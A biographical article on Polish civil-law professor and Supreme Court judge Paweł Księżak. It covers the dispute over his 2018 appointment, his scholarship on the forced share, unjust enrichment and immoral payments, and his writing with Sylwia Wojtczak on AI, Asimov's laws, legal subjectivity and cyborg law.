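# Paweł Księżak: civil-law scholar, Supreme Court judge and writer on the private law of artificial intelligence

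## Education, university posts, legal practice and the Supreme Court

Paweł Księżak is a professor of civil law at the University of Łódź and has been a judge of Poland's Supreme Court (Sąd Najwyższy) since October 2018. In Poland, civil law means private law, which governs relations between persons, including contracts, property, inheritance and damages. His earlier writing covers traditional areas of the field, chiefly inheritance, unjust enrichment and personal rights. Since about 2018 he has also written on how private law should treat artificial intelligence, mostly with the legal theorist Sylwia Wojtczak.

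Readers outside Poland will probably come across his name on one of those later works. Inside Poland, it also comes up in a legal dispute, ongoing since 2018, over how the state appointed a group of Supreme Court judges that includes him. The dispute does not concern his personal conduct.

### The Polish academic ladder and his place on it

Polish universities use two scales, and English tends to use the word "professor" for both. The first consists of degrees and a title that belong to the person. A law graduate is a magister (mgr), roughly a master of laws. The next degree is the doctorate (dr), followed by the habilitation, a further research degree whose holder writes "dr hab." before the name. The highest rank is the title of professor ("prof. dr hab."), which the President of the Republic confers. The second scale consists of university posts, such as assistant professor, associate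 professor and professor. A person's post need not match their degree. For example, the University of Lodz lists one associate professor in its Department of Civil Law who has only the doctorate, alongside others who have the habilitation.

On 15 May 2024, President Andrzej Duda gave Księżak the title of professor, the highest rank on the academic scale. Księżak is number 87 of the 130 people named in the order, published in the official gazette, Monitor Polski, as *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej z dnia 15 maja 2024 r. nr 115.5.2024* (2024), and one of two lawyers. The order lists him with his previous rank, "dr hab.", so he already had a law degree, a doctorate and the habilitation.

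The date explains why a book of his from March 2024 describes him as an associate professor, while later documents describe him as a full professor. The University of Lodz now lists him as "prof. dr hab." and as one of two people in the department who hold the post of professor.

He has also practised law, for some years as a solicitor. In Poland, both the adwokat (advocate) and the radca prawny (legal adviser) advise clients and represent them in court. "Solicitor" has no exact Polish equivalent. Here it probably means radca prawny, though translators are not consistent.

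### The chamber and the appointment of October 2018

Księżak sits in the Chamber of Extraordinary Control and Public Affairs (below, the Extraordinary Control Chamber), which the Supreme Court Act of 8 December 2017 created. The chamber is named after the extraordinary complaint, a remedy that lets certain public bodies challenge final court judgments. One of those bodies is the Ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich), who defends citizens' rights. The chamber also rules on election protests and the validity of elections, which another chamber handled before 2018, according to the broadcaster TVP Info. Many extraordinary complaints are ordinary private-law cases about debts or estates, so Księżak's expertise in inheritance and unjust enrichment is relevant to the chamber's work.

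In Poland, the National Council of the Judiciary (KRS) proposes judges and the President appoints them. The dispute over the 2018 appointments began with a change to the law on the KRS, which parliament passed on the same day as the Supreme Court Act. Judges had previously chosen the judges who sit on the council, but in 2018 the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, chose them under the new rules. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (2021) treats this change as a source of legal doubt about every Supreme Court judge the council went on to select. The objection is that a parliamentary majority that picks members of the council has a hand in picking the judges it proposes.

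In May 2018 the President announced 44 vacancies in the Supreme Court, 20 of them in the Extraordinary Control Chamber (Monitor Polski, *Obwieszczenie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej z dnia 24 maja 2018 r. nr 127.1.2018*, 2018). On 28 August the new council (KRS) adopted resolution 331/2018, which put forward candidates, including Księżak, for those 20 posts.

At that time the Supreme Administrative Court, a separate court from the Supreme Court, heard appeals against KRS resolutions. On 27 September 2018 it suspended the execution of resolution 331/2018. Such a suspension bars anyone from acting on a resolution until the court has decided whether it is lawful.

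Thirteen days later, on 10 October 2018, President Duda went ahead and appointed 19 Supreme Court judges on the motion of the KRS. *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej z dnia 10 października 2018 r. nr 1130.48.2018* (2018), published in Monitor Polski, lists Paweł Sławomir Księżak as number 7. Other orders that day brought the total to 27 new Supreme Court judges, according to Agence Europe (2018). The agency also reported that at the end of September the European Commission had asked the EU Court of Justice to suspend the new law on the court because it lowered judges' retirement age. That case concerned outgoing judges and has no direct bearing on Księżak.

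Later the Supreme Administrative Court annulled resolution 331/2018 altogether. The President's order stayed in force.

There are two separate complaints about Księżak's appointment. The first is that a politically chosen KRS proposed him, which applies to everyone the KRS has put forward since 2018. The second is that the President acted on a proposal whose execution a court had suspended. This complaint applies to a much smaller group, and most of the later litigation about Księżak depends on it. If the Constitution requires a proposal from the KRS, critics can question whether the President had an effective one on 10 October. Defenders of the appointments reply that appointing judges is the President's own constitutional power and that no court can undo an appointment once it is made.

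The Supreme Court's annual report, *Informacja o działalności Sądu Najwyższego w roku 2018* (2019), attributes the older chambers' trouble forming panels that year mainly to uncertainty about the judges affected by the new retirement rules. It also cites uncertainty about the status of the new judges, in light of similar orders that the Supreme Administrative Court had issued on 25 September.

### The Ombudsman's request to exclude him

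The question became acute for Księżak himself in the autumn of 2025, in a case about a debt. In July 2016 a district court in Poznań had ordered a person identified in the file as J. B. to pay a company 32,408.27 zloty, with interest at four times the central bank's lombard rate (the rate at which it lends to banks against collateral). In March 2024 the Ombudsman filed an extraordinary complaint in support of the debtor, asking the Supreme Court to quash the judgment and either dismiss the claim or send the case back. Księżak and another judge of the 2018 group, Tomasz Demendecki, were drawn for the panel.

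On 4 September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in another Polish case, C-225/22, a dispute between two companies. Because of that ruling, the Ombudsman asked the Supreme Court on 10 October to exclude Księżak and Demendecki from the debt case. Sąd Najwyższy's *II NSNc 156/24* (2025) sets out the request and the court's answer.

The EU Court had held that other courts must in certain circumstances treat a ruling of the Polish Supreme Court as non-existent. The Ombudsman reasoned that these circumstances arise when at least one member of the panel took office under a KRS resolution whose execution was suspended at the time, a form of appointment the EU Court had already criticised in December 2023. In his view, they do not cover every judge appointed since the KRS changed. Because Księżak and Demendecki both took office under suspended resolutions, he saw a high risk that a later court would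 disregard a judgment they gave, and he considered it his duty to keep that risk as small as possible for people who come to him for help.

If the panel quashed the 2016 judgment, a debtor like J. B. would no longer owe the debt. But if the company then persuaded another court that the panel's ruling does not exist, the old judgment would be back and the debtor would have won nothing. The Ombudsman had brought the case to the Supreme Court himself, and he wanted it to give a ruling that other courts would recognise.

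### The Supreme Court's answer

Judge Elżbieta Karska, sitting alone, dismissed the request on 7 November 2025. Her reasons run to more than twenty pages and go well beyond what was needed to dismiss it.

Karska first had to decide whether to consider the request at all. The Supreme Court Act sends challenges to a judge's independence to the Extraordinary Control Chamber, but bars the chamber from examining a request that would require it to assess whether the judge's appointment was lawful. The Supreme Court applied that rule in a case about another judge, Marek Motuk. Karska instead considered the request, holding that a party's constitutional right to a court outweighs the wish to keep such requests out, and that any doubt about the panel should be addressed. She then found the request unfounded.

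Her narrowest and best ground is that the Ombudsman had given no reason to doubt the judges' impartiality in this particular case. The Code of Civil Procedure lets a party have a judge excluded for such a reason, for example a personal tie to one of the parties, but the Ombudsman had made no argument about Księżak or Demendecki as individuals, or about their relation to the company or the debtor. The Supreme Court Act also provides that the circumstances of a judge's appointment cannot be the only basis for questioning that judge's independence. Taken by itself, this is a coherent reading of Polish procedure, and it also confirms that nobody in the case had accused Księżak of doing anything wrong.

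Karska held that the President's act of appointment binds the Supreme Court for as long as it stands. She accepted that the Supreme Administrative Court had suspended the KRS resolution and later annulled it, but in her view a judge who hears a request for exclusion has no power to weigh what those decisions mean for the appointments. She thought the Ombudsman was really asking for two judges to be removed from office and had picked the wrong procedure for it. She did not decide whether the appointments were lawful despite the suspension, because she found that her court could not examine that question.

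Her treatment of the EU Court is harder to accept. Karska wrote that its judgments are addressed to the legislature and the executive, that they cannot be a legal basis for a Polish court's decision, and that EU law had in any case played no part in the debt dispute. The last point is true of the debt itself, but the first two contradict the EU Court's long-standing position that national courts must themselves set aside national rules that conflict with EU law. They also do not really address the Ombudsman's worry about how other courts would behave. If some of those courts follow the EU Court, the debtor faces a real risk, whatever the Extraordinary Control Chamber thinks of their reasons.

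Karska called that worry premature as well, since no court can treat a ruling as non-existent before it has been given. That is correct, but a party who waits for the ruling before raising the problem has already taken the risk. She also held that requests to exclude a judge based only on how the judge was appointed are an abuse of procedure, because they delay the case and serve a purpose other than the one exclusion is meant for.

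Awkwardly, the law sends such requests to the Extraordinary Control Chamber, which, as TVP Info notes, consists of people appointed after 2017 on the proposal of the changed KRS. Karska was ruling on colleagues from a different batch of appointments, since her name is not in the order of October 2018, but their position resembles hers in one of the two disputed respects.

### A dispute about a group

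Księżak's case is one of several similar ones. On 23 September 2025 the Ombudsman asked the court to exclude Maria Szczepaniec and Adam Redzik, numbers 16 and 12 in the same presidential order, from a case about an estate for which a district court had issued two conflicting decisions on the heirs. Karska dismissed that request too, on 13 October, in Sąd Najwyższy's *II NSNc 67/24* (2025). Long passages of the reasons are identical to those in Księżak's case, which suggests that nothing depended on the individual judge. The same sequence of dates, with suspension on 27 September 2018 and appointment by the President on 10 October, came up in a matter before Sąd Najwyższy about Marek Siwek, number 14.

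TVP Info reports that the government disputes the status of the whole chamber, relying on the case law of the EU Court and the European Court of Human Rights. Prime Minister Donald Tusk and the President both signed the May 2024 order that made Księżak a titular professor. This does not contradict the government's position, since the title is awarded for scholarship and has no connection with the court.

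By the end of 2026 neither side had prevailed. The text of the Supreme Court Act issued in April 2026 still lists the Extraordinary Control Chamber among the court's five chambers (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2026). In July President Karol Nawrocki, Duda's successor, appointed four more Supreme Court judges. The prosecutor general, Waldemar Żurek, called them "neo-judges", the usual hostile term for judges who owe their posts to the changed KRS (Gazeta.pl, *Uroczystość w Pałacu Prezydenckim. Karol Nawrocki powołał czterech sędziów Sądu Najwyższego*).

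Members of the 2018 group have continued to rule on cases. Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski wróci na stanowisko prezesa TK?* (2026) reports that Szczepaniec, by then president of the court's Professional Liability Chamber, sat in November 2026 on a panel whose decision about two Constitutional Tribunal judges immediately divided her colleagues. Księżak was a sitting judge in November 2025, when Karska's order left him on the panel in the debt case.

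## Inheritance, unjust enrichment and personal rights: his civil-law specialism

The author note in Księżak and Wojtczak's 2023 book lists Księżak's main research fields as personal rights, unjust enrichment, liability for damage and inheritance law. It also lists four monographs, dozens of papers and contributions to two commentaries on the Civil Code, the 1964 statute that contains most of Polish private law. Two of his monographs are about subjects on which Polish lawyers still disagree, the forced share and payments for immoral purposes.

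### The forced share

A Polish testator can leave everything to a friend or a charity. Without a will, the property goes to relatives under the Code's rules on intestacy. The forced share (zachowek) is a compromise between the two. It lets a close relative who gets nothing or too little claim money from the heirs. *System zachowku w prawie polskim* examines how this fits with the constitutional freedom to make a will, and notes that every European legal order protects the closest relatives in some way. Because the Polish claim is only for money, an heir who inherits a flat keeps it but has to raise the money to pay the claim.

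Article 991 of the Code gives the claim to descendants, the spouse and parents if they would have inherited on intestacy. The claim is usually for half the value of the intestate share, or two-thirds if the claimant is permanently unable to work or is a minor descendant.

Suppose a widow with two adult children leaves her whole estate, worth 600,000 złoty, to her daughter. Without the will, her son would have received 300,000. He can claim 150,000 from his sister, or 200,000 if he is permanently unable to work. Gifts the mother made during her lifetime may raise the figure, because article 993 adds some of them back to the estate for the calculation.

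Parliament amended these rules in 2023, when it introduced the family foundation, an entity to which a business owner can transfer assets for the family's benefit. *Zmiany w instytucji zachowku wprowadzone ustawą z 26.01.2023 r. o fundacji rodzinnej* (2024) points to an apparent conflict between the foundation and the children's claims, because property the owner moves into a foundation is no longer in the estate when the children make those claims. Under the amended Code, some of that property counts when their claims are calculated, but the fractions in article 991 stayed the same.

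The Constitution does not prescribe this particular scheme, and Zoń (2022) notes in *Zachowek* that it does not specify the size of the claim or who may bring it. Much therefore depends on how courts interpret the Code. Księżak takes a position on several such questions of interpretation in *Zachowek w polskim prawie spadkowym* ("The forced share in Polish inheritance law"), published in 2010 and again in 2012.

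### Can a parent leave something to a friend?

One of them concerns the ordinary legacy, a clause in a will that obliges an heir to give something to another person, for example 10,000 złoty to the testator's friend. Under Article 998, heirs who are themselves entitled to a forced share owe legacies only out of what they inherit above "the value of the inheritance share" used to calculate their forced share. Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether this value is the full intestate share or the forced share itself, which is half or two-thirds of the intestate share.

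Antoszek, Henclewski and colleagues (2022), in *Przegląd orzecznictwa Sądu Najwyższego w sprawach cywilnych*, repeat a standard example. A parent leaves 90,000 złoty to three sons in equal parts, so each receives 30,000, which is also his intestate share. If an heir owes legatees only from what exceeds his intestate share, no son owes anything. If he owes from what exceeds his forced share, an adult son who can work keeps 15,000 and may owe up to 15,000, so the three together may owe up to 45,000. Under the intestate-share limit, an only child who inherits everything from a widowed parent can likewise ignore every ordinary legacy in the will.

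Księżak found the first reading hard to accept because under it a testator in a typical family could not effectively impose any legacy on a spouse or descendant.

The Supreme Court had used the forced share as the limit in January 2001, but on 8 September 2021 it chose the full intestate share instead. A legatee had sued a group of heirs for shares in a property, and the Warsaw Court of Appeal had asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Księżak was by then a judge of the Supreme Court, but in a different chamber. The judges in the 2021 case relied mainly on wording. Article 998 refers to an "inheritance share", while article 999, which limits what such an heir owes to other forced-share claimants, refers to the heir's "own forced share". The judges reasoned that different words should have different meanings and that a court that treated them as the same would be making law.

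Karol Szadkowski, who wrote this part of the review, agrees with Księżak and considers the resolution a clear step backwards. He also answers the argument from wording. The forced share in article 999 is the final sum, after adjustments such as a deduction for unusually expensive schooling that the parent paid for. If article 998 refers to the sum before those adjustments, the two phrases still differ.

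Oddly, heirs would then have more protection against legatees than against other relatives who claim a forced share. Szadkowski answers this with Księżak's argument that a forced-share claimant who cannot collect enough from one heir can turn to the other heirs and to people who received gifts. An ordinary legatee has no claim against the recipients of gifts, so the relative is still better placed.

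On balance, Księżak and Szadkowski have the better case, although the court's reading fits the words "inheritance share" more naturally. It is hard to believe that anyone meant to write a rule under which a small bequest to a friend fails whenever the heir is an only child. The resolution formally binds only in the case that prompted it, so another court could still adopt Księżak and Szadkowski's reading.

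### Enrichment without a loss

The law of unjust enrichment deals with gains that have no legal basis. If someone mistypes an account number and the money reaches a stranger, article 405 of the Code requires the stranger to return it, even though they have broken no contract and done nothing wrong. Teaching slides from Uniwersytet Wrocławski (2022) list four conditions for unjust enrichment: one party has gained, another has become poorer, the gain and the loss have a common source, and the gain lacks a legal basis.

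In his part of a 2022 commentary on the Code, edited by Konrad Osajda, Księżak argues that the second and third conditions do not belong on the list. In his view, a claimant does not need to prove that their own assets shrank.

A famous footballer sued two companies that had used his image in advertising without his consent. His contract with one of them had expired. The trial court awarded him money for the harm to his personal rights, but the appeal court awarded him lost profits instead. In December 2020 the Supreme Court rejected that basis too, because he had not claimed the loss of a fee that somebody else would have paid him. It relied instead on article 405 of the Civil Code, which covers unjust enrichment. The companies had obtained something people normally pay for, the use of a star's image, so they owed him roughly what a licence would have cost.

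That result follows easily if no loss is required. The court kept the requirement but found the loss in the infringement of the player's exclusive right to exploit his image. Mariusz Zelek, who discusses the judgment in the review by Antoszek and colleagues, thinks that this makes the word "loss" meaningless and that Księżak is wrong to drop the requirement. For Zelek, a loss means fewer assets or more debts. An unauthorised advert does not reduce the player's assets, and it may even make his image more valuable.

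Zelek also argues that claimants would have little practical reason to sue for damages if they could collect a licence fee under article 405. To recover lost profits as damages, they must show with near certainty that they would have earned them, and a claim for the fee would not require this. His argument seems overstated. An enrichment claim depends on what the defendant gained, so a claimant who lost more than that would still have a reason to prove the loss and seek damages.

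Zelek's argument from copyright law is stronger. The Polish copyright statute gives holders of economic rights a separate claim to the infringer's gains. For a person's image, it refers instead to the rules that protect an author's moral rights, which do not include that claim. If article 405 already allowed anyone to recover such gains without showing a loss, the separate claim would have little purpose. Zelek accepts that people in the footballer's position need better protection, but he wants parliament to provide it.

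### What happens to a bribe

Księżak's *Świadczenie niegodziwe* (2007; roughly, "The immoral payment") devotes more than 300 pages to a single provision on unjust enrichment, article 412 of the Code.

If a builder bribes an official for a permit, the agreement is void, so the payment has no legal basis and the ordinary rules would return it to the builder. Rosiak (2015), in *Karny charakter instytucji przepadku świadczenia z art. 412 k.c*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which a court must either help the person who gave the bribe by ordering repayment or let the official keep the money.

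Polish law has treated payments made for unlawful or immoral purposes in three ways. The Code of Obligations of 1933 barred the payer's claim, which usually left the money with an equally guilty recipient. Under the Civil Code of 1964, the payment went automatically to the state. Since a reform in 1990, a court may, but need not, order forfeiture to the state if someone knowingly made the payment in exchange for an unlawful act or for an immoral purpose. Księżak's book compares these rules with Roman law, five continental systems and the common-law rule that, when both sides are equally at fault, the party holding the money keeps it. It also covers the court procedure for forfeiture and the overlap with criminal law.

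Scholars disagree about whether the forfeiture is a punishment, which matters because a punishment should not pass to the wrongdoer's heirs. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the duty to surrender an immoral payment ends when the debtor dies, although the state can still claim the object itself from an heir who has it. Księżak traced that ruling to an assumption that article 412 imposes a quasi-penalty modelled on criminal law. Adam Szpunar, whose draft became the article's present text, thought that the 1990 reform had made the article an ordinary part of unjust enrichment. Rosiak disagrees, pointing out that the state still takes the money by court order, as it does after a criminal conviction.

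### Personal rights and liability for damage

Personal rights protect interests such as health, privacy, reputation and a person's image. Someone whose rights are infringed can ask a court to stop the infringement and order a remedy such as an apology. The court can also award money for distress, as the trial court did for the footballer.

In 2012 Księżak and Wojciech Robaczyński, a colleague at Łódź, also published an article in Palestra, a journal for advocates, on the legal effect of a dead person's wishes about burial and remembrance. Polish law treats the bond between the living and their dead as a personal right of the surviving relatives, who may disagree with one another or with what the deceased wanted. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the deceased's wishes come first. The relatives named in the statute on cemeteries decide only what those wishes leave open.

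Liability rules determine when a victim of harm can make someone else pay for it. Polish law generally requires fault but drops that requirement for some dangerous activities, so a pedestrian hit by a car can usually recover damages from its keeper even if nobody drove badly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dawn of Cyborg Law*, Księżak (2024) treats it as well established that harm people cause with machines, such as cars, differs from harm caused by their "natural" acts. He then asks whether this distinction can survive once a person and a machine act as one.

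### The commentaries and three basic concepts

A commentary on a code goes through the statute article by article, collecting the judgments and scholarly disputes on each provision and adding the commentator's own view. Księżak has contributed to at least two, probably the ones his author note refers to. Wolters Kluwer published the first, on the Civil Code's general part, in 2009 and a second edition in 2014. The publisher's list names only Małgorzata Pyziak-Szafnicka as editor, but lawyers cite the 2014 edition with Księżak as her co-editor. The other commentary is from C.H. Beck. Its volume on the general part, *Kodeks cywilny* (Borysiak, Grochowski and colleagues, 2017), has thirteen authors, including Księżak. His commentary on article 405 appeared in the 2022 edition.

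The general part contains concepts that the rest of private law relies on. In his later writing on AI, Księżak considers how far three of them can apply to machines.

A declaration of intent is conduct that shows a person's will to bring about a legal effect, such as signing a lease or raising a hand at an auction. Someone who waves to a friend across the auction room does not intend to buy anything, but the auctioneer may reasonably think otherwise. Courts then have to decide how much weight to give to what the person meant and how much to what others could understand.

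Capacity for juridical acts is the ability to change one's legal position by one's own acts, for example by making a contract. Under Polish law, children under 13 have none, although they can validly make small everyday purchases. Between 13 and 18, capacity is limited, so a sixteen-year-old can buy a cinema ticket alone but needs a parent's consent to buy a laptop on credit. Adults normally have full capacity.

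Legal subjectivity is the status of being able to hold rights and duties. Every human being has it from birth, and companies have it too. A newborn can inherit and own a flat, although the parents must manage it. A dog cannot inherit anything, so the most a testator can do is leave money to a person and instruct them to look after the dog.

A person can be a full legal subject with little or no capacity to act. In Poland a seventeen-year-old can inherit but cannot make a valid will, because making one requires full capacity for juridical acts.

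## How he came to write on AI and to work with Sylwia Wojtczak

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament, which cannot start EU legislation itself, used a treaty provision to ask the European Commission to propose a directive on civil-law rules for robots. It recommended a register of advanced robots, each with its own number, as well as compulsory insurance and funds to compensate victims. It also asked the Commission to consider whether some robots should have a legal status of their own.

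The request covered only intelligent robots. Under the resolution's definition, such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts to its surroundings, has at least a minor physical form and is not alive. The ability to learn is optional. A self-driving car fits this definition, but a share-trading program does not, because it has no physical form.

In *Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Księżak and Wojtczak call the resolution the first attempt at a wide debate on AI and civil law. They think its importance "cannot be overestimated", because lawmakers would find it hard to change direction later. That overstates the importance of a non-binding text. In September 2022, more than five years after the resolution, the Commission proposed two directives on liability, which Księżak and Wojtczak think only partly met the request.

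Księżak was already writing about AI in 2017, when he contributed a ten-page chapter on its capacity to hold rights and duties to a volume in honour of the civil lawyer Biruta Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska. Wojciech Robaczyński, his co-author on burial wishes, edited the volume. The Parliament's resolution dates from the same year, so it is hard to tell whether the resolution prompted his interest in AI or gave him a reason to pursue it further.

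### The first grant

The National Science Centre, the Polish state agency that funds basic research, then supported a project led by Księżak, number 2018/29/B/HS5/00421. In the Centre's short public summary, *Civil law and artificial intelligence*, the applicants present the project as a direct response to the Parliament's request and call its principles a possible "good starting point". They also thought the research was necessary regardless of what the Parliament wanted, because AI was developing very fast, most legal writing about it was too general to help with civil law, and the few book-length studies of robot law drew on common law.

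The project's stated basic goal was to find out whether civil law was ready for AI. A sceptic could say that the applicants had already answered this question, since they were "convinced" from the start that civil law needed "urgent, very deep changes on many levels". They had a more open mind about which changes to make, and about whether civil law could "absorb" AI or faced a revolution.

Many of their questions concern contracts. If a company's purchasing software orders a thousand machine parts at ten times the usual price, the traditional solution is to treat the order as the company's own. The applicants ask whether that is enough, and how the software relates to existing concepts such as the messenger and the representative. A messenger only carries someone else's declaration of intent, so a court looks at what the sender meant. A representative makes their own declaration, which binds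 someone else, so the representative's mistake or bad faith can matter. If the software resembles a representative, a court would have to decide what it means for software to be mistaken.

Other questions concern liability for damage, with self-driving vehicles and medical and care robots as the main examples. The applicants also ask whether AI's growing autonomy can, or even must, lead to some form of legal subjectivity.

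They planned to combine philosophical argument with analysis of statutes, comparative law and legal history, and they found the methods of cognitive linguistics "particularly attractive". They ruled out sociological methods because at that stage they wanted to develop basic ideas, not study how these would work in practice. The project could therefore produce new concepts but little evidence of how companies or courts were dealing with AI.

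The grant also funded at least one other member of Księżak's department. Pfeifer-Chomiczewska (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contractual Liability under Polish Law. Selected Issues*, credits a grant whose number differs from his in one digit, almost certainly a misprint. Her conclusions are milder than the view the project started from. She finds that the existing rules on contractual liability still work to a considerable extent when a business buys an AI system, and she expects serious difficulty only if AI itself becomes a party to a contract.

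### What Wojtczak brought

Sylwia Wojtczak, a legal philosopher and theorist in the same university's Department of Legal Policy, joined the grant as an investigator. She studies legal language, the values behind the law, and how lawyers think. Before the AI project, she led another that applied conceptual metaphor theory to legal language. According to that theory, people understand abstract things through more familiar ones, as lawyers do when they call a company a "person".

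Wojtczak's influence is clearest in the introduction to the 2023 book, where she and Księżak distinguish terms from concepts. A term is a label, and a concept is the set of beliefs attached to it. When something new appears, lawmakers can give it a new name or extend an existing name to cover it. Polish lawmakers did the first when they added the English word "leasing" to the Civil Code alongside "najem", the traditional word for a rental agreement. They did the second when they extended the crime of handling stolen goods, which had covered only tangible things, to computer software.

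Both courses cause problems. New names multiply until people can no longer follow the law, while stretching existing names leads people to misunderstand each other. The authors think this second problem affects the debate on legal personality for AI, in which people use the same word for different concepts.

Judging by what each had published before, Wojtczak probably wrote this passage, whose footnotes cite her earlier work on metaphor, and Księżak, the civil lawyer of the two, presumably contributed most of the detailed civil law.

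### Testing Asimov's Laws

One of their first joint articles attacked the opening principle of the resolution that had inspired the project. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented three laws for robots in the 1940s. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. In the 1980s Asimov added a "zeroth" law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity.

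The Parliament opened its general principles with Asimov's laws. It addressed them to the designers, producers and operators of robots because, it said, the laws cannot be converted into machine code. In *Prawa Asimova, czyli science fiction jako fundament nowego prawa cywilnego* (Forum Prawnicze, 2020), Księżak and Wojtczak ask what each law would mean as a rule of civil law.

They find the zeroth law useless for this purpose, because humanity cannot sue for damages. Criminal and administrative law would suit it better.

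The first law has a different flaw. An AI that wins at poker leaves its opponents poorer, and a robot that cleans a warehouse well may put a worker out of a job. Both cause harm in the everyday sense, but both are lawful. Civil law needs rules to separate permitted harm from harm that requires compensation, and it already has them. Once lawyers interpret "harm" according to those rules, the first law adds nothing to the old principle that one must not injure others. The first law also leaves out companies, which can suffer losses too.

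The ban on harm through inaction would change the law, but the authors doubt that it could work. A medical robot that had to help everyone in need would become a free public service, even if its owner had bought it to earn money. Robots also differ in what they can do, and nobody can expect a robot vacuum cleaner to rescue someone drowning in the bath. The authors consider shifting the burden of proof as robots become more versatile, so that those responsible for a robot would have to show that it did not need to act. They still see no obvious way to decide whom a robot must protect.

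They argued that only people with a right to use a robot should be able to give it orders. The user usually loses something when a robot refuses an order, so the robot would have to compare that loss with the harm that obeying would do to others. They thought engineers could block orders to kill or maim, but a system able to judge less obvious cases, such as the limits of free speech, seemed impossible to them. But AI models now make such judgments every day when they refuse some requests and accept others, although they make mistakes.

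The law on self-protection raises the question of whether a robot is a thing or a legal subject. If it is a thing, the authors think it should never defend itself against a human, since that could put a person in a worse position than a machine. But if the law recognised an advanced AI as a legal subject, they see no good reason why it should sacrifice itself to a human whim.

They conclude that the laws cannot serve as a basis for legislation and that the Parliament's reference to them is redundant, since the resolution lists the same values elsewhere. From this they infer that the Parliament cited the laws because people were caught between two pictures of robotics: an older one, in which a robot is an artificial human being, and a newer one, in which its cognitive abilities matter and its shape hardly does.

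In the abstract they call this explanation speculation, which is fair. The drafters may have included a reference with no legal function simply because everyone would recognise it. The authors also allow for this when they suggest that the laws may be only a rhetorical device.

### AI or robots?

If a robot's shape hardly matters, a law should not be defined around robots. Księżak and Wojtczak took up this problem in *AI versus robot*, also from 2020, in the journal Law, Innovation and Technology. According to Pfeifer-Chomiczewska, they propose basing a new European framework for civil law on the concept of AI instead of the robot.

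The choice affects which harms the law covers. A program can give a patient the same wrong diagnosis from a hospital computer or a wheeled robot, but the 2017 definition would cover only the robot. A law based on AI would still need separate rules for physical danger, since a heavy robot, unlike a chatbot, can crush someone. Księżak and Wojtczak accept that robots and AI differ, and in their 2023 book they expect administrative law to go on classifying machines by function, as it does with drones and medical devices.

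In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil liability for artificial intelligence, and in April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined an "AI system" as software. Księżak and Wojtczak note that both steps agree with their conclusion, but they do not claim to have influenced either one.

In 2020 Księżak also published a long chapter of his own on AI and autonomous robots in medicine, in a multi-volume work on Polish medical law.

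### The 2023 book and the turn to cyborgs

The Asimov article ends with a remark by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that a new way of thinking is not fully established until someone rewrites the textbooks. The 2023 book starts from the same idea. Księżak and Wojtczak complain that lawyers adapt to AI "step by step and bit by bit" and hide new ideas under old names to give an impression of continuity. They go through the basic concepts of private law, from legal subjectivity to liability, and ask which need rewriting.

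Springer published Księżak and Wojtczak's book in a series on law and technology. They wanted it to last "for more than a year", so they allowed for AI stronger than any that existed. They left out superintelligence because they thought nobody could predict its consequences. They checked some of their sources as late as October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By then Księżak had started a second line of work without Wojtczak. His author profile in the 2020 Asimov article already listed transhumanism, the use of technology to take people beyond their natural limits, among his interests. In 2021 he began a series of articles on the law of cyborgs in the law review Głos Prawa (The Voice of Law). For him a cyborg is a human being joined very closely and lastingly to a machine, especially one that supports the mind.

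In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dawn of Cyborg Law* (2024), Księżak writes that when machine learning took off in the mid-2010s, the search for legal solutions began "virtually in the dark". Lawmakers had not decided whether to regulate AI, robots or only high-risk AI, and some of their rules were out of date before they came into force. He wants to discuss cyborgs now so that lawyers do not repeat those mistakes. He expects the union of humans and machines to be the main challenge for the law in the second half of this century, and suggests that AI law may turn out to be a special case of cyborg law.

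The book has 84 pages, and Księżak made it free to read and reuse under a Creative Commons licence. He produced the illustrations with AI image generators. Adam Redzik, one of the judges appointed with him in October 2018, edited it. The 2018 grant funded the book, although the applicants had not mentioned implants or enhanced humans in their summary.

### A grant for cyborg law

On 28 November 2025 Księżak won funding for a project called "The Technologically Enhanced Human in Private Law: Body, Legal Personhood, and Liability". The National Science Centre's *Lista wniosków OPUS zakwalifikowanych do finansowania w ramach konkursu OPUS 29* (2025) gives the sum as 446,032 złoty. His application ranked third of the sixteen funded in the law and politics panel. Only two of the sixteen received less, so he probably plans to work alone or with a small team.

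The summary on the National Science Centre's website, under number 2025/57/B/HS5/00102, lists the main questions. One is whether a permanent brain implant should count as part of the body. The answer determines whether someone who damages it injures a person or damages property, and it affects who may repair, replace or reclaim the device. Księżak also asks how to judge fault when a person and a built-in AI direct an action together, and whether the law needs new categories of legal subjectivity for people with different degrees of integration.

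That last question is hard to reconcile with the 2024 book, in which Księżak saw serious drawbacks in defining cyborgs by how closely they are joined to a machine. He pointed out that a chip in a watch and a chip under the skin may do exactly the same job, so it is unclear why the law should treat them differently. He will have to answer that objection himself, because he now plans to model the "cyborg body" by levels of integration.

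He has since worked on legal subjectivity outside technology. In June 2026 a Łódź colleague, Michał Rupniewski, won funding from the same agency to study whether continental private law could recognise ecosystems as persons. According to the University of Lodz's *UniLodz Researcher Among Winners of the Prestigious NCN OPUS 30 Competition!* (2026), the idea came from conversations in the faculty's corridors, and Rupniewski names Księżak among the colleagues who worked on the proposal.

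## Can AI be a legal subject? The ideas he has defended

In their 2023 book, Księżak and Wojtczak argue that AI can be a legal subject, within narrow limits. They propose that an AI system could hold a few rights and powers, such as the power to sign a contract for its user, while remaining someone's property in other respects. They reject both full legal personality for AI and the view that AI is just another tool. Most of the argument about subjectivity comes from Wojtczak's solo article, *Endowing artificial intelligence with legal subjectivity* (2022), so its premises are probably more hers than his.

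### From social life to legal status

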